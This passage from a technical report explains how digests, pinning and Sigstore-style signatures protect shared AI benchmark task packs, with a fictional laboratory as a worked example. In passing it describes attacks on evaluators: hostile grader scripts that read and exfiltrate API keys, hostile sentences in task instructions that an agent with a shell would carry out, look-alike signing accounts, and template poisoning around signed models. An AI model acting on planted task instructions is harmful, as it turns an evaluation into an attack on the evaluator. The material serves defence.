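# Signing and Provenance for Shared AI Benchmark Tasks

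## What a benchmark task pack contains and how it can go wrong

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring each attempt, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. A task pack bundles one or more of these tasks with their instructions, computer environments, data, scoring code and often a reference solution. The person or organisation that releases the pack is its publisher, and the code or model inside it that scores an attempt is its grader. The people who run a benchmark are often not the people who wrote it. An evaluator might download a stranger's task pack, leave an AI agent to work through it overnight, and report that the agent solved 62 of 100 tasks.

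An evaluator who uses a shared task pack runs a stranger's programs and reports, under their own name, a score that those programs produced. Software distributors have long dealt with the risk of running strangers' programs, and signing and provenance records are among their main tools against it. Benchmark tasks are similar enough to software for these tools to carry over, at least in part. Harbor's developers, who maintain a framework for running AI agents on tasks, tell task authors to think of a task as a software package, with versions and upkeep. Trusting the score is harder, because a program can be exactly what its publisher released and still measure the wrong thing.

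### The parts of a pack

The Harbor format makes a convenient specimen, since more than one tool reads it. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, created it, and Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes the same folders for users of Inspect, a separate evaluation framework. (The registry for container images that Project Harbor's *The Harbor blog* covers is an unrelated project with the same name.)

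A Harbor task is a folder, and Harbor's *Overview* describes its layout. A collection of tasks, called a dataset, can also have two files of its own. Most of the code runs inside containers, which are isolated sets of files and processes that a program such as Docker builds and starts on a host computer.

| Part | What it holds | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | The text that the agent reads | Never, though the agent acts on it |
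| `task.toml` | Names, time limits, network rules, environment variables | Mostly settings, but it can include commands that run inside the containers |
| `environment/` | A Dockerfile (the recipe for the container) or an equivalent, plus data | When Docker or a cloud service builds and starts the container |
| `tests/` | The grader: `test.sh` and its supporting files | After the agent stops |
| `solution/` (optional) | `solve.sh`, the reference solution | When someone runs the "oracle" agent, which replays it |
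| `dataset.toml` | The manifest, a list of the tasks with a digest for each | Never |
| `metric.py` (optional) | A script that combines the task scores into overall figures | After the grading |

The instruction is plain text, but an agent with a command line will tend to carry out what it reads there, so a hostile sentence can do the same harm as a hostile script. Reference solutions also look inert, but new users who follow Harbor's guide to Terminal-Bench 2.0 run all of them, one script per task, to check their installation before any AI system is involved.

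The evaluator can run the containers in Docker on their own computer or in a sandbox rented from a cloud company such as Daytona or Modal. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes task, agent and sandbox as parts that users can mix freely. A container on a laptop normally keeps the pack's code away from the evaluator's files, but on Linux it shares the host's kernel, so it gives weaker protection than a separate machine would.

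According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, a container has full network access unless `task.toml`, which the pack author writes, restricts it. By default, the grader runs in the same container as the agent. It can read the agent's working files there, as well as its environment variables, the named settings in which programs commonly keep passwords and API keys. If the environment section of `task.toml` requests variables from the evaluator's own computer, Harbor first asks the evaluator to approve them. In May, Harbor (2026) added an optional separate sandbox for the grader, partly as a security boundary. The developers now recommend it to task authors and plan to make it the default.

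All of these protections depend on the software that runs the pack. Harbor refuses to start a task if the sandbox provider cannot enforce the task's network rule. Other runners may do less. Prime Intellect's own software also accepts Harbor tasks, but an undated page by the company listed support for running tasks without network access among the features still missing.

### From the author's folder to the reported score

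Suppose an engineer at Quillmere, a fictional laboratory, publishes version 1.0 of Quillmere-100, a pack of 100 tasks. Each task asks an agent to repair a broken bookkeeping program inside a Linux container. Each task's grader writes 1 if the program then gives the right totals and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the average. All 100 containers start from the same base image, a ready-made file system that the laboratory keeps outside the pack. The evaluator with the score of 62 works at a university unconnected to Quillmere.

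Some problems originate with the task's author. A hostile author can plant code in a Dockerfile or test script, where it will run on every evaluator's system. Well-meaning authors can also cause problems. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* says that developers using the older Terminal-Bench format sometimes accidentally copied the `tests/` directory into the container image, where an agent could read the tests. Harbor gave the environment its own folder partly to prevent this.

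Harbor's guide for people who convert existing benchmarks lists more such mistakes, including instructions that leak the solution and graders whose tolerances differ from the original's. Converters must first show that the reference solution passes every task. They then run the same agent and model several times on both the original and the conversion. If every score on one version is higher than every score on the other, the guide tells them to treat the gap as a systematic error in the conversion until they have evidence otherwise. This check is sensible, but it only shows that the copy agrees with the original, so a grader that was wrong in the original will still pass.

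The next weak point is the publishing account. Harbor's *Publishing a dataset* describes how a publisher signs in through GitHub and uploads the pack with one command. Anyone who steals the Quillmere engineer's login can release a doctored version under the laboratory's name. If Quillmere has never registered, an impostor may be able to claim the name `quillmere` without stealing a login, because the registry (the service evaluators use to find and download packs) creates an organisation's name the first time someone publishes under it.

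Names can also mislead without any intent to deceive. Harbor's guide asks converters to file a benchmark under its owner's name if it has a clear owner, and to list the original benchmark's authors, rather than themselves, in the author field of `task.toml`. This gives fair credit, but a reader who treats the field as a record of who wrote the files in the folder will be wrong.

The Harbor team used to review datasets before listing them publicly. On this older route, which Harbor's *Registering Datasets* describes, a publisher put the tasks in a public Git repository, recorded the exact commit (a saved state of the repository), and asked the team to accept the entry. In March, Harbor (2026) announced a self-service registry, comparing it with Docker and with PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The team still reviews conversions that contributors submit for it to publish, but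 other account holders can publish directly to their own organisations.

An intruder or a dishonest operator could alter the registry's stored copy. A more mundane problem is an unannounced revision. Quillmere finds that six of its graders are too strict about rounding, loosens them and publishes again. The label `latest` moves to the new version, and an evaluator who names no version receives it. Harbor also gives each version a digest and a revision number, so an evaluator who knows about the change can still request the old version, subject to the registry's pinning rules.

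The download then sits on the evaluator's disk. For packs that come directly from a Git repository, Harbor keeps a local cache and reuses its copy of any commit it has already fetched. If a colleague edits a cached grader while debugging and forgets to undo the change, the next run will use the edited grader unless the runner checks the files again.

A pack can change its behavior over time even if nobody edits it, because much of what it runs is stored elsewhere. The sample Dockerfile in Harbor's guide starts from an image labeled `python:3.13-slim` and installs more packages from the network. The sample test script downloads pytest, a standard testing tool, when grading begins. Whoever controls these outside files can change the task, even unintentionally through a routine update. Quillmere's shared base image is one such dependency, and all 100 tasks use it.

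The last step is the report. A reader who sees "62% on Quillmere-100" has to take the evaluator's word for the version used, the number of tasks attempted and the result itself.

### Harm to the machine and harm to the score

Two different things can suffer along this route, and protection for one does little for the other.

The first is the evaluator's machine and whatever the evaluator's programs can reach from it. The easiest target is probably an API key. Many agents run inside the task's container with a paid key for the AI model in their environment variables. With Harbor's defaults, a hostile test script could read that key and send it out over the open network. Renting a cloud sandbox moves the code off the evaluator's laptop, but the key goes with the agent, and the evaluator still pays if someone else uses it. Someone stealing keys has good reason to leave the grading alone, so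 a malicious pack may well return accurate scores.

A score can be wrong even when the task pack contains no hostile code. No sandbox will catch a grader that writes 1 for every attempt, because it can do so inside a locked container with no network access. The size of the error depends on which file is faulty. One bad grader in Quillmere-100 can shift the result by at most one point out of 100. A bad `metric.py` can set the result to any value, regardless of the graders' outputs, and a change in the shared base image can affect every task at once.

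Some of these errors lower the score just as a weak AI system would. Harbor's sample test script writes 0 whenever the pytest command ends in an error, and the command can fail because a download failed. Suppose a package disappears from the internet and ten of Quillmere's graders stop working, seven of them on tasks the agent had solved. The evaluator will report 55 instead of the correct 62, and readers won't be able to tell why from the total.

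Revisions can also change a score without anyone noticing. Harbor has a regrade command that applies a new grader to an agent's saved work without running the agent again. In the command's sample output, the average score falls from 1.000 to 0.500. These figures are only an example, but they illustrate why a score means little without the exact version of the grader that produced it.

### Digest, signature, provenance and attestation

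Four terms recur in every attempt to make packs trustworthy, and people often use them loosely. Each answers a question of its own.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. Comparing digests shows whether two files have the same bytes. Harbor uses SHA-256, which produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size. Changing one character in one Quillmere grader changes the pack's digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. The check is only as reliable as how the evaluator obtained the digest. An intruder who replaces both the pack in the registry and the digest beside it will fool an evaluator who compares the two.

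A signature lets an evaluator check who approved a file. The publisher keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the file's digest to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can verify that the signature fits the file, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. Signing would therefore expose the intruder who swapped the pack and its digest, provided that the evaluator knows which public key is Quillmere's. Someone who steals the private key can still sign an altered pack, and a pack with six broken graders will still verify if Quillmere signs it. The publishing procedure that Harbor documents has a login and digests but no signing step, so evaluators have to rely on the registry's account records to know who published a pack.

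Provenance is the record of where something came from, who made it and how. For Quillmere-100, it might include the Git commit that holds the source files, the digest of the base image, the commands that assembled the pack and the machine that ran them. An investigator can use this record to trace a bad grader back to the change that introduced it. But an unsigned record doesn't prove who made the pack, because anyone can type a laboratory's name into the author field of `task.toml`.

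An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an identified file, build or run. Quillmere could put its provenance record in one. A second laboratory could issue another, stating that it replayed all 100 reference solutions against the pack with a given digest and that 98 passed. The signature shows that the second laboratory made the claim, but whether to believe the claim depends on the laboratory.

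Developers and researchers have used these pieces to address the evaluator's problem in four ways. The first is to record a digest of every part of the pack, so that any later change shows. The second is to sign the pack and record how it was built, so that an evaluator can check who approved it and trace it to its source. The third is to document where the tasks came from and what they measure, so that a reader can judge whether the score means what it seems to. The fourth is to prove which tasks the evaluator ran and with what result, so that the reader doesn't have to trust the evaluator's account.

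## Fixing a pack's contents with digests and pinned commits

Benchmark maintainers often repair their tasks after release, and the repairs change scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which people and language models had reviewed before release. The audit found faults in 28 tasks, and the repaired set became Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the researchers ran 19 agents on both versions, scores moved by as much as 12 percentage points and some agents changed rank by up to three places.

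*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected a benchmark of 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and booking meetings. The fixes affected 8% to 14% of the tasks, depending on which changes one counts. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one.

Honest maintainers improved their own tasks in both benchmarks, and no attacker was involved. Yet a reader who compared an old score with a new one could easily have mistaken the repairs for progress in AI. Cases like these are the best argument that evaluators most need exact version identity, meaning certainty that two people who name the same pack ran the same bytes. Pinning a pack means naming its exact version by a digest or a commit, instead of using a label that can move to a newer version.

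Other safeguards also depend on pinning. A signature or security review is of little use to an evaluator who can't tell whether it covers the copy on their disk. Pinning takes little work because the publisher has no private key to guard, the evaluator doesn't have to judge anyone's reputation, and a registry can compute the digests during the upload. Buchanan and colleagues want every benchmark release to have a number, a digest for each task and a public record of what changed.

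### A five-point gain from six repairs

Suppose Quillmere loosens its six overly strict graders and publishes the result as version 1.1 of Quillmere-100. An AI model solves 50 of the other 94 tasks. It also repairs the bookkeeping program in five of the six affected tasks, but the repaired programs round their totals in a way that the old graders reject and the new ones accept. The same model therefore scores 50 out of 100 on version 1.0 and 55 on version 1.1.

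Suppose a second model scores 53% on version 1.1. It looks three points better than the first model's published 50%, but it is two points worse when both are tested on version 1.1.

A digest for the whole pack would show a reader the mismatch. Digests for the individual tasks are more useful, because 94 of them are the same in both versions. A reader who has the results for each task can compare the two models on only those 94, where the first model scores 53% (50 of 94) on either version. An evaluator who saved the agent's work would need to regrade only the other six.

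A digest changes whether someone corrects a typo in a comment or replaces a grader, so it doesn't show how much a change matters. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench handle this with version numbers. Under the scheme they introduced with Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new first number means evaluators must rerun their agents because the tasks or the agent's environment changed. A new second number means they should regrade saved work, and a new third number means they can reuse old results. Quillmere's looser graders would correctly be labeled version 1.1 under this scheme. But the version number depends on the publisher's judgment, while anyone can recompute a digest, so a careful report would give both.

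### One digest for a whole benchmark

A report can't comfortably print 100 digests, and it doesn't need to. A manifest reduces them to one:

1. Quillmere's software packs each task folder into an archive, a single file, and computes that archive's SHA-256 digest.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each task's name beside its digest, along with the digest of `metric.py`.
3. It computes the SHA-256 digest of the manifest itself, which becomes the top-level digest for the whole pack.

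If *H* is the SHA-256 function and *Tᵢ* is the archive of task *i*, then the task's digest is *dᵢ = H(Tᵢ)*. The manifest *M* lists the task names, their digests *d₁* to *d₁₀₀*, and the digest of the scoring script. The top-level digest is *D = H(M)*.

An evaluator verifies the pack in the opposite order. They take *D* from a source they trust, such as a published paper, then download the manifest and check that its digest equals *D*. If they match, the evaluator can rely on the digests the manifest lists, so they compute the digest of each downloaded file and compare it with the file's entry.

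If an intruder changes one character in the grader for task 37, the archive no longer matches *d₃₇*. If the intruder also edits the manifest to fit the new archive, the manifest no longer matches *D*. An evaluator who needs only task 37 can catch the change by downloading the manifest and that archive.

Identical folders can produce different digests when packed, because an archive may record the order and timestamps of files as well as their contents. Packing software can prevent these false alarms by standardizing the order and timestamps.

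Manifests can also help people settle small factual disputes. The announcement of Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives the number of changed tasks as 28, while the release's page on Harbor Hub, the website of Harbor's registry, gives it as 26. Anyone with manifests for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the version before it could count the digests that differ, though the count would include trivial edits.

### What the registries pin

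The older Terminal-Bench registry is a single file, `registry.json`. According to Terminal-Bench's *Registry*, each entry gives a dataset's name and version, a Git repository and branch, a commit and a list of task names. Contributors add an entry through a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers review. The commit pins the tasks as a group rather than individually, so someone comparing two entries would have to fetch both commits to learn which tasks differed. The project's Terminal-Bench listing included the launch set twice, the second time with patches for a newer version of the software that ran it.

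Harbor's self-service registry pins each task separately. Every version receives a digest and a revision number, and publishers can add tags such as `v1.0`. Evaluators can request a version by any of the three. Harbor's dataset manifest follows the first two steps above. The registry's announcement doesn't specify which bytes the dataset's own digest covers, so an evaluator who wants a digest that others can recompute independently could publish `dataset.toml` with the file's SHA-256.

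The manifest protects a dataset from changes to tasks that other people maintain. If Quillmere adds another laboratory's task, Harbor selects the latest version by default and records its digest. The dataset then keeps that version until Quillmere asks for an upgrade. Publishing refreshes the digests of any tasks in the dataset's own folder. If Quillmere keeps a task elsewhere on its disk, the engineer has to add it again after editing it, or the manifest will still point to the old version.

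Harbor therefore provides exact identifiers with little overhead, as expected from the argument for pinning, but evaluators don't have to use them. Harbor Hub's suggested command for running Terminal-Bench 2.1 doesn't specify a version, and the announcement of Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses the tag `4.0.0` instead of a digest. Harbor's publishing guide doesn't guarantee that a tag such as `v1.0` will keep pointing to the same contents. People who set up their own registry can also omit the commit, in which case Harbor fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch. The developers advise them to use full commits for reproducible runs.

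Inspect Evals adopted a stricter approach after a looser one caused problems. The project began in May 2024 as a shared collection of evaluations for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. Contributors put their code into a single repository, which the maintainers distributed as one software package. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers ran leading models on part of each new evaluation and investigated any result that differed from the published one by more than 5%. They also had to repeat their manual tests whenever an implementation changed.

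By 2026 the repository held more than 120 evaluations, and pinning library versions had become a problem. If one evaluation needs version 1 of a Python library and another needs version 2, a single package can't normally install both. Looser version requirements avoid the conflict, but then a library update can change how an old evaluation behaves. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the maintainers also found that full quality checks put off contributors and took too much work as the collection grew. Helm, a package manager for software on server clusters, had already abandoned a shared repository that grew too large.

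On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluation code and opened its Register. Authors now keep their evaluations in their own repositories, and each one installs separately with its own libraries. For each evaluation, the Register stores a short file that points to the repository and an exact commit. In September the package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) still directed people with new evaluations to the Register.

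Pinning is compulsory there. An automated check rejects an entry unless it gives a full 40-character commit that exists in a public GitHub repository, and no maintainer can waive the check. The reviewer also notifies the people the entry lists as the evaluation's maintainers and asks for their acknowledgement. According to Inspect Evals, Anthropic's Claude model then reads the code for new entries and changed commits, checking whether the description is accurate and looking for hazards such as cryptocurrency mining or credential theft. A maintainer can override Claude's objections.

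The exact commit makes that review more useful because users clone the same commit that Claude examined. A later change by the author doesn't reach the Register until someone submits a new commit, which triggers another review. The Register's format also stores the commit behind each published result separately, since the pin may have changed after the run. The tradeoff is that evaluators lose the longer quality checks that the old repository required for admission. Most such checks now only inform users, so a correctly pinned evaluation can still be faulty.

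### Dependencies that change outside the pack

Terminal-Bench 1.0 included a task called `download-youtube`. Merrill and Shaw (2025) recall in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that YouTube kept changing its protections against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. The task's digest could have stayed the same throughout, because the changes happened on YouTube's servers.

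Version 2.0 was better protected because its developers pinned ready-built container images, which fix the installed software more firmly than a Dockerfile does. But the tasks could still use the internet, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reported nine tasks whose outside dependencies had changed since the developers built the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues later put the number at 12. Such drift can raise scores as well as lower them. In one of the 12, `overfull-hbox`, a broken environment left the grader with no correct answer to compare against, and it accepted work it should have rejected. The average pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

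Packs that ship only a Dockerfile are more exposed. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded less than two years earlier, in 2023. Only 72% still worked. The researchers could compare the installed packages in 1,096 of the new images with those in the originals, and every package version matched in only 70. Their sample came from ordinary GitHub projects, so the rates for benchmark tasks may be higher or lower, but a task that installs packages from the network faces the same problem.

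Pinning a task's dependencies is also part of the remedy. A sample Harbor configuration file identifies a container image as `some-org/some-name:some-tag`. The task's digest covers that text but not the image it points to. According to *Tag Immutability Rules*, from the container registry also called Harbor, an ordinary tag can move from one image to another, while a digest always points to the same build. That registry lets project owners lock their tags. Docker's registry, Docker Hub, offers a similar lock as a beta feature that users have to enable. A task author can avoid the issue by identifying the image by its digest.

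Inspect Evals is inconsistent about whether external assets must be pinned. The explanation of the Register lists pinned external assets as a requirement, but the user guide's list omits them, and none of the Register's automated checks tests for them.

Pinning a file doesn't preserve it. When Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images that the original builds had uploaded, 2,079 were no longer accessible. A publisher who wants a pack to still work in five years has to store the images and downloaded packages somewhere durable, which costs far more than adding digests to a manifest.

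Live websites are harder still, since a publisher can't pin a service that someone else runs, but the publisher can build a substitute. In the first release of *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, 180 of the 300 tasks use mock applications that the benchmark's developers control. Scores from an imitation shop or bank are easier to reproduce but may be a poorer guide to how the agent would handle a real one.

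Evaluators can detect much of this drift by replaying the reference solutions before a run. If a solution that used to pass now fails on unchanged files, something outside the pack has probably changed. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this test because the cheaper AI models they tried as reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. Every case of drift in their audit broke the reference solution, but the test would miss drift that affects only other ways of solving a task.

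### Same bytes, different score or publisher

Two evaluators can run identical, working packs and still get very different scores. Buchanan and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 in two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its attempts. At the standard time limits, the model scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in the other, and much longer limits closed the gap. That gap is bigger than any shift they measured between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. A digest of the pack can fix its default time limits, but the evaluator also has to report the harness and any changed settings.

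The two versions also ranked the 19 agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean identical rankings). Someone who only wanted to separate strong agents from weak ones could have used either version. Exact version identity matters most for comparing close rivals and tracking progress over time.

A digest also doesn't identify a publisher, and a superseded version that Quillmere has withdrawn still matches its old digest. The Register's notice to maintainers only partly protects against impostors, because whoever submits an entry also lists its maintainers.

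A signature could link the digest to the laboratory, but the Register's user guide didn't describe signatures in June 2026, and Harbor's publishing guide still had no signing step in August. Signing tools already exist for container images. Administrators of an unrelated container registry, also called Harbor, can block downloads of any image that lacks a signature, according to its *Sign Artifacts with Cosign or Notation*.

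## Signing a pack so its publisher can be checked

Publishers of AI models face much the same problem as Quillmere. One organisation produces a folder of files, a hub stores it, and strangers download and run it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that supports security tools for open-source software, introduced a common signature format for such folders, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Its reference tool, `model_signing`, lists the files in a folder and signs the list, so it would also work on a task pack.

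### Why model publishers sign

Google (2023) argued for signing models, using PoisonGPT as an example. In that demonstration, a security company altered an open model and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Google argued that with signatures, a tampered model would either fail verification or let investigators trace the attacker. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. Benchmarks have the same division between publisher and evaluator.

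The fullest version of the argument is in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group. It recommends that producers sign specific claims about their work and that consumers decide whose claims to believe. It describes three kinds of claim:

- An integrity claim ties an artifact to a digest. Quillmere might claim that version 1.1 of Quillmere-100 has the digest *D*.
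- A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the artifact. Quillmere might claim that its build script assembled version 1.1 from a particular Git commit.
- A property claim covers anything else. CoSAI's example is a model's score on a benchmark. A second laboratory's report on replaying Quillmere's reference solutions would be another.

Every claim includes the name of the person or organisation making it. The evaluator first decides whether to trust that identity, then verifies the signature, and only then relies on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the evaluator knows who made it and can stop trusting them. Signers don't have to prove a claim before signing it, which makes the approach practical but leaves the checking to others. An evaluator can test an integrity claim in seconds by recomputing a digest, but testing a property claim may mean rerunning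 100 reference solutions.

CoSAI twice overstates what signing does. It claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model, which is nearly right for people who verify signatures and know whose to expect. But a compromised registry could still respond to a request for version 1.1 of Quillmere-100 with version 1.0 and its genuine signature. Verification would succeed, and the evaluator would run the six overly strict graders, so an evaluator who needs a particular version still has to pin it. CoSAI also suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence, but a laboratory that signs six broken graders only makes it easier to show who released them.

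### What the signature file contains

OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, called `model.sig` by default. CoSAI preferred this to putting signatures inside the model files, which would have meant adapting every model format. Task packs come in several formats as well, so the choice suits them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the file's main parts, which fit inside one another. From the inside out, the layers are:

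1. **File digests.** The tool computes a digest for every file and pairs it with the file's path. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it uses SHA-256 unless the signer chooses another method, and it can split very large files into pieces to work faster.
2. **The in-toto Statement.** in-toto is an open standard for attestations about software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a short record with a list of subjects (the files or other artifacts, each with its digest), a predicate type that identifies the kind of claim, and an optional predicate with the details. In OMS this record carries the manifest.
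3. **The DSSE envelope.** The Dead Simple Signing Envelope holds the Statement, a label giving its data type, and the signature over both.
4. **The Sigstore bundle.** Sigstore is an OpenSSF project for signing software. Its bundle format adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

If *M* is the manifest and *k* is Quillmere's private key, the signature is *s = Sign(k, M)*. The evaluator verifies that *s* is valid for *M*, then checks the files against *M* as with an unsigned manifest. An intruder who edits a grader and changes *M* to match makes the signature invalid. Because OMS computes digests for individual files instead of archives, it also avoids the false alarms that changed timestamps can cause.

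A signed manifest avoids the problems of signing each file separately and of signing the whole pack as one archive. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if a producer signs each file separately, users could combine files that the producer never meant to go together. Someone could pair Quillmere's old graders with its new reference data, and every signature would still verify. Signing one archive would prevent this, but an evaluator who wanted a single task would have to download the whole pack.

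Anyone who adapts the format for task packs should take care with file paths. Under in-toto's general rule, a verifier matches subjects by digest alone and doesn't need their names. A verifier that did only this could accept a pack in which someone had swapped the graders for tasks 37 and 38, since both digests would still be on the list. The OMS tool also compares paths, but its documentation is inconsistent about where the list of files is stored. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, the package page for a preview build of the tool, puts the files among the Statement's subjects, while Sigstore's *model_signing* puts the model's components in the predicate.

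For now, an OMS signature mainly shows that files have not changed since they were signed. Maruseac and colleagues reserved a section of the format for extra fields, such as a model's training data, but said support for it would come later.

### Keys, certificates and logins

A signature is useful only if the evaluator can connect it to Quillmere. OMS supports three main ways of making that connection.

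| Method | What Quillmere must protect | What the evaluator must know beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | A private key | The matching public key | A thief can sign packs until evaluators learn of the theft |
| Certificate chain | A private key | Which certificate authority to trust, and the name to expect | Certificates expire, and an authority can certify the wrong party |
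| Sigstore's keyless method | A login account or an automated workflow | The identity and login provider to expect | Anyone who controls the account can sign |

A long-lived key is the simplest option. Quillmere creates one pair of keys and signs every release with it. The tool also works with hardware devices that hold the private key.

With a certificate chain, an authority that the evaluator already trusts confirms, directly or through intermediate authorities, that a public key belongs to Quillmere. The evaluator then doesn't need to collect a separate key from every laboratory. Quillmere could also issue a certificate to itself, but no outside party would have confirmed its identity. Red Hat warns that many organisations disapprove of such certificates.

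The keyless method does use a key, but nobody has to store it:

1. The engineer starts the signing tool and logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login provider issues a token that identifies the account.
2. The tool creates a temporary pair of keys. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate linking the temporary public key to the account.
3. The tool signs the Statement with the temporary private key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
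4. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, adds a dated entry for the signature. A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which later removal or alteration of an entry can be detected.
5. The tool saves the certificate and proof of the log entry in the bundle.

Sigstore's developers recommend this method as the default for signing models. An automated workflow can also use it, and on GitHub, for example, the identity is then the address of the workflow file and its branch or version tag. Woodruff (2023) demonstrated a stricter check with Sigstore's general-purpose software, requiring a particular workflow, version tag, commit and release event. Under this check, an intruder who tricked the same workflow into signing other files still couldn't pass them off as that release.

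A workflow identity would probably suit Quillmere better than an engineer's email address, because it doesn't change when the engineer leaves. The laboratory would then have to control who can edit the workflow.

### Signing and verifying Quillmere-100

Suppose Quillmere keeps things simple and signs version 1.1 with a shared Google account, `release@quillmere.example`. The engineer runs `model_signing sign quillmere-100` and logs in. The tool writes `model.sig`, which the engineer uploads with the pack.

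The evaluator downloads the folder and its signature file, then runs `model_signing verify` on them with the expected identity and login provider. The evaluator has to supply these last two values because, according to Sigstore's documentation, verification has no sensible default. A setting that accepted any valid signer would also accept an impostor. Both the identity and the login provider must match, so a signature that Quillmere made through Google will fail if the evaluator names GitHub.

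The evaluator therefore needs to know, before running the check, that Quillmere signs as `release@quillmere.example` through Google. IBM gives the signing address for its Granite models in the verification instructions. But if the evaluator copies the address from the page that hosts the pack, an intruder who controls that page can replace the pack, the signature and the address together. It would be safer to get the address from a published paper or the laboratory's own website.

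An evaluator needs a trustworthy source for a publisher's signing identity, just as for a digest. Each release has a new digest, but the identity can stay the same for years. Once the evaluator has established it, they can use it to verify version 1.2 and every later release, which is the main practical advantage of a signature over a published digest.

The tool then confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate and that Rekor has an entry for the signature. It compares the identity and login provider with the ones the evaluator gave. It checks the signature over the Statement. Finally, it computes new digests for the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. If everything matches, it reports "Verification succeeded".

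Suppose somebody changes one character in the grader for task 37. The first three parts still succeed because the signature file hasn't changed, but the last comparison fails, so the tool rejects the whole pack. When Red Hat deleted a configuration file from a signed model in 2025, the tool reported "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch" without naming the missing file. An evaluator who gets a similar message can find the changed grader by comparing the digests listed in `model.sig` with fresh ones, but still won't know whether an attacker or a careless colleague edited it.

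CoSAI advises consumers to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before using it. Only the second check would catch the colleague who edited a cached grader while debugging. Harbor users would have to script both checks themselves.

### Lost keys, expired certificates and look-alike names

If a disk failure destroys the only copy of Quillmere's long-lived private key, the old signatures will still verify, but the next release will need a new key. Evaluators can't tell from an unfamiliar key alone whether it comes from Quillmere or an impostor, so the laboratory has to announce the change somewhere they already trust. A backup of the old key would let it sign the announcement.

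Theft of a signing key is worse because packs the thief signs will pass verification. A plain signature carries no reliable date, so evaluators can't tell releases signed before the theft from those signed afterward. CoSAI cites the risk of leaked keys as a reason for the move to short-lived certificates.

The keyless method leaves no permanent key to steal, but someone who takes over the Google account can sign as Quillmere. Each such signature leaves a public entry in the log, which helps the laboratory notice. The log can expose this misuse but can't prevent it, although Sigstore's developers say its purpose is to stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The log accepts the entry, and anyone who downloads the pack before Quillmere notices will see a valid signature. Somebody at the laboratory also has to watch the log, which a small benchmark team may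 never do.

Researchers often rerun a benchmark years after its release, when the certificate used to sign it may have expired. A verifier that checks an ordinary certificate against today's date will then reject a valid pack, while one that ignores the expiry date may accept a signature that someone made much later with a stolen key. A trustworthy record of the signing time solves both problems. Sigstore's certificates expire soon after signing, but its log, Rekor, records when the pack was signed, so an evaluator can confirm years later that the certificate was valid then.

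Look-alike names are harder to deal with. An impostor can register `release@quilmere.example`, with one "l" missing, and obtain a genuine certificate for it. Fulcio confirms that a person controls an account, not that the account belongs to a well-known laboratory. If an evaluator copies the address from the impostor's page, verification will succeed. The misspelling used in PoisonGPT could therefore work on signed models too, although the log would preserve the account name the attacker used.

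Even honest publishers can write their identities inconsistently. IBM's instructions spell its address in lower case in the text but with capital letters in the command, and software that compares exact characters would treat these as different names. Another risk is that if Quillmere closes and its web domain lapses, the domain's next owner could recreate the release account and use it to sign new packs.

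### Files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files its manifest lists. By default, the OMS tool leaves out files that Git uses for its records and settings. The signer can also exclude other files, and one example in Sigstore's documentation skips `README.md`. That does little harm in a model folder, but if the signer of a task pack skipped `instruction.md`, anyone could rewrite what the agent reads without invalidating the signature.

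*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) demonstrated the danger of signing only part of a package. The researchers left the AI models unchanged but altered the templates and settings around them, which changed the output that users saw. Their changes were harmless, such as an added banner. In their main test of five models, the changes succeeded 91% to 100% of the time without defenses, and 75% to 82% of the time when a signature covered the model but not the surrounding files. Whatever the exact rates, a signature can't reveal changes to files it doesn't list.

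Signing the whole bundle protects against an outsider who alters a package that somebody else signed. Arif and colleagues conclude that it blocks their attack, but their attacker is a developer who repackages a model and uploads it again. That developer could sign the entire altered bundle under their own name, so signing the whole bundle helps only evaluators who insist on the original publisher's identity.

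For Quillmere-100, full coverage means signing `task.toml`, `dataset.toml` and `metric.py` as well as the graders.

The signature also doesn't reach files stored elsewhere, such as a base image, unless a signed file pins them by digest.

### Packs converted to another framework

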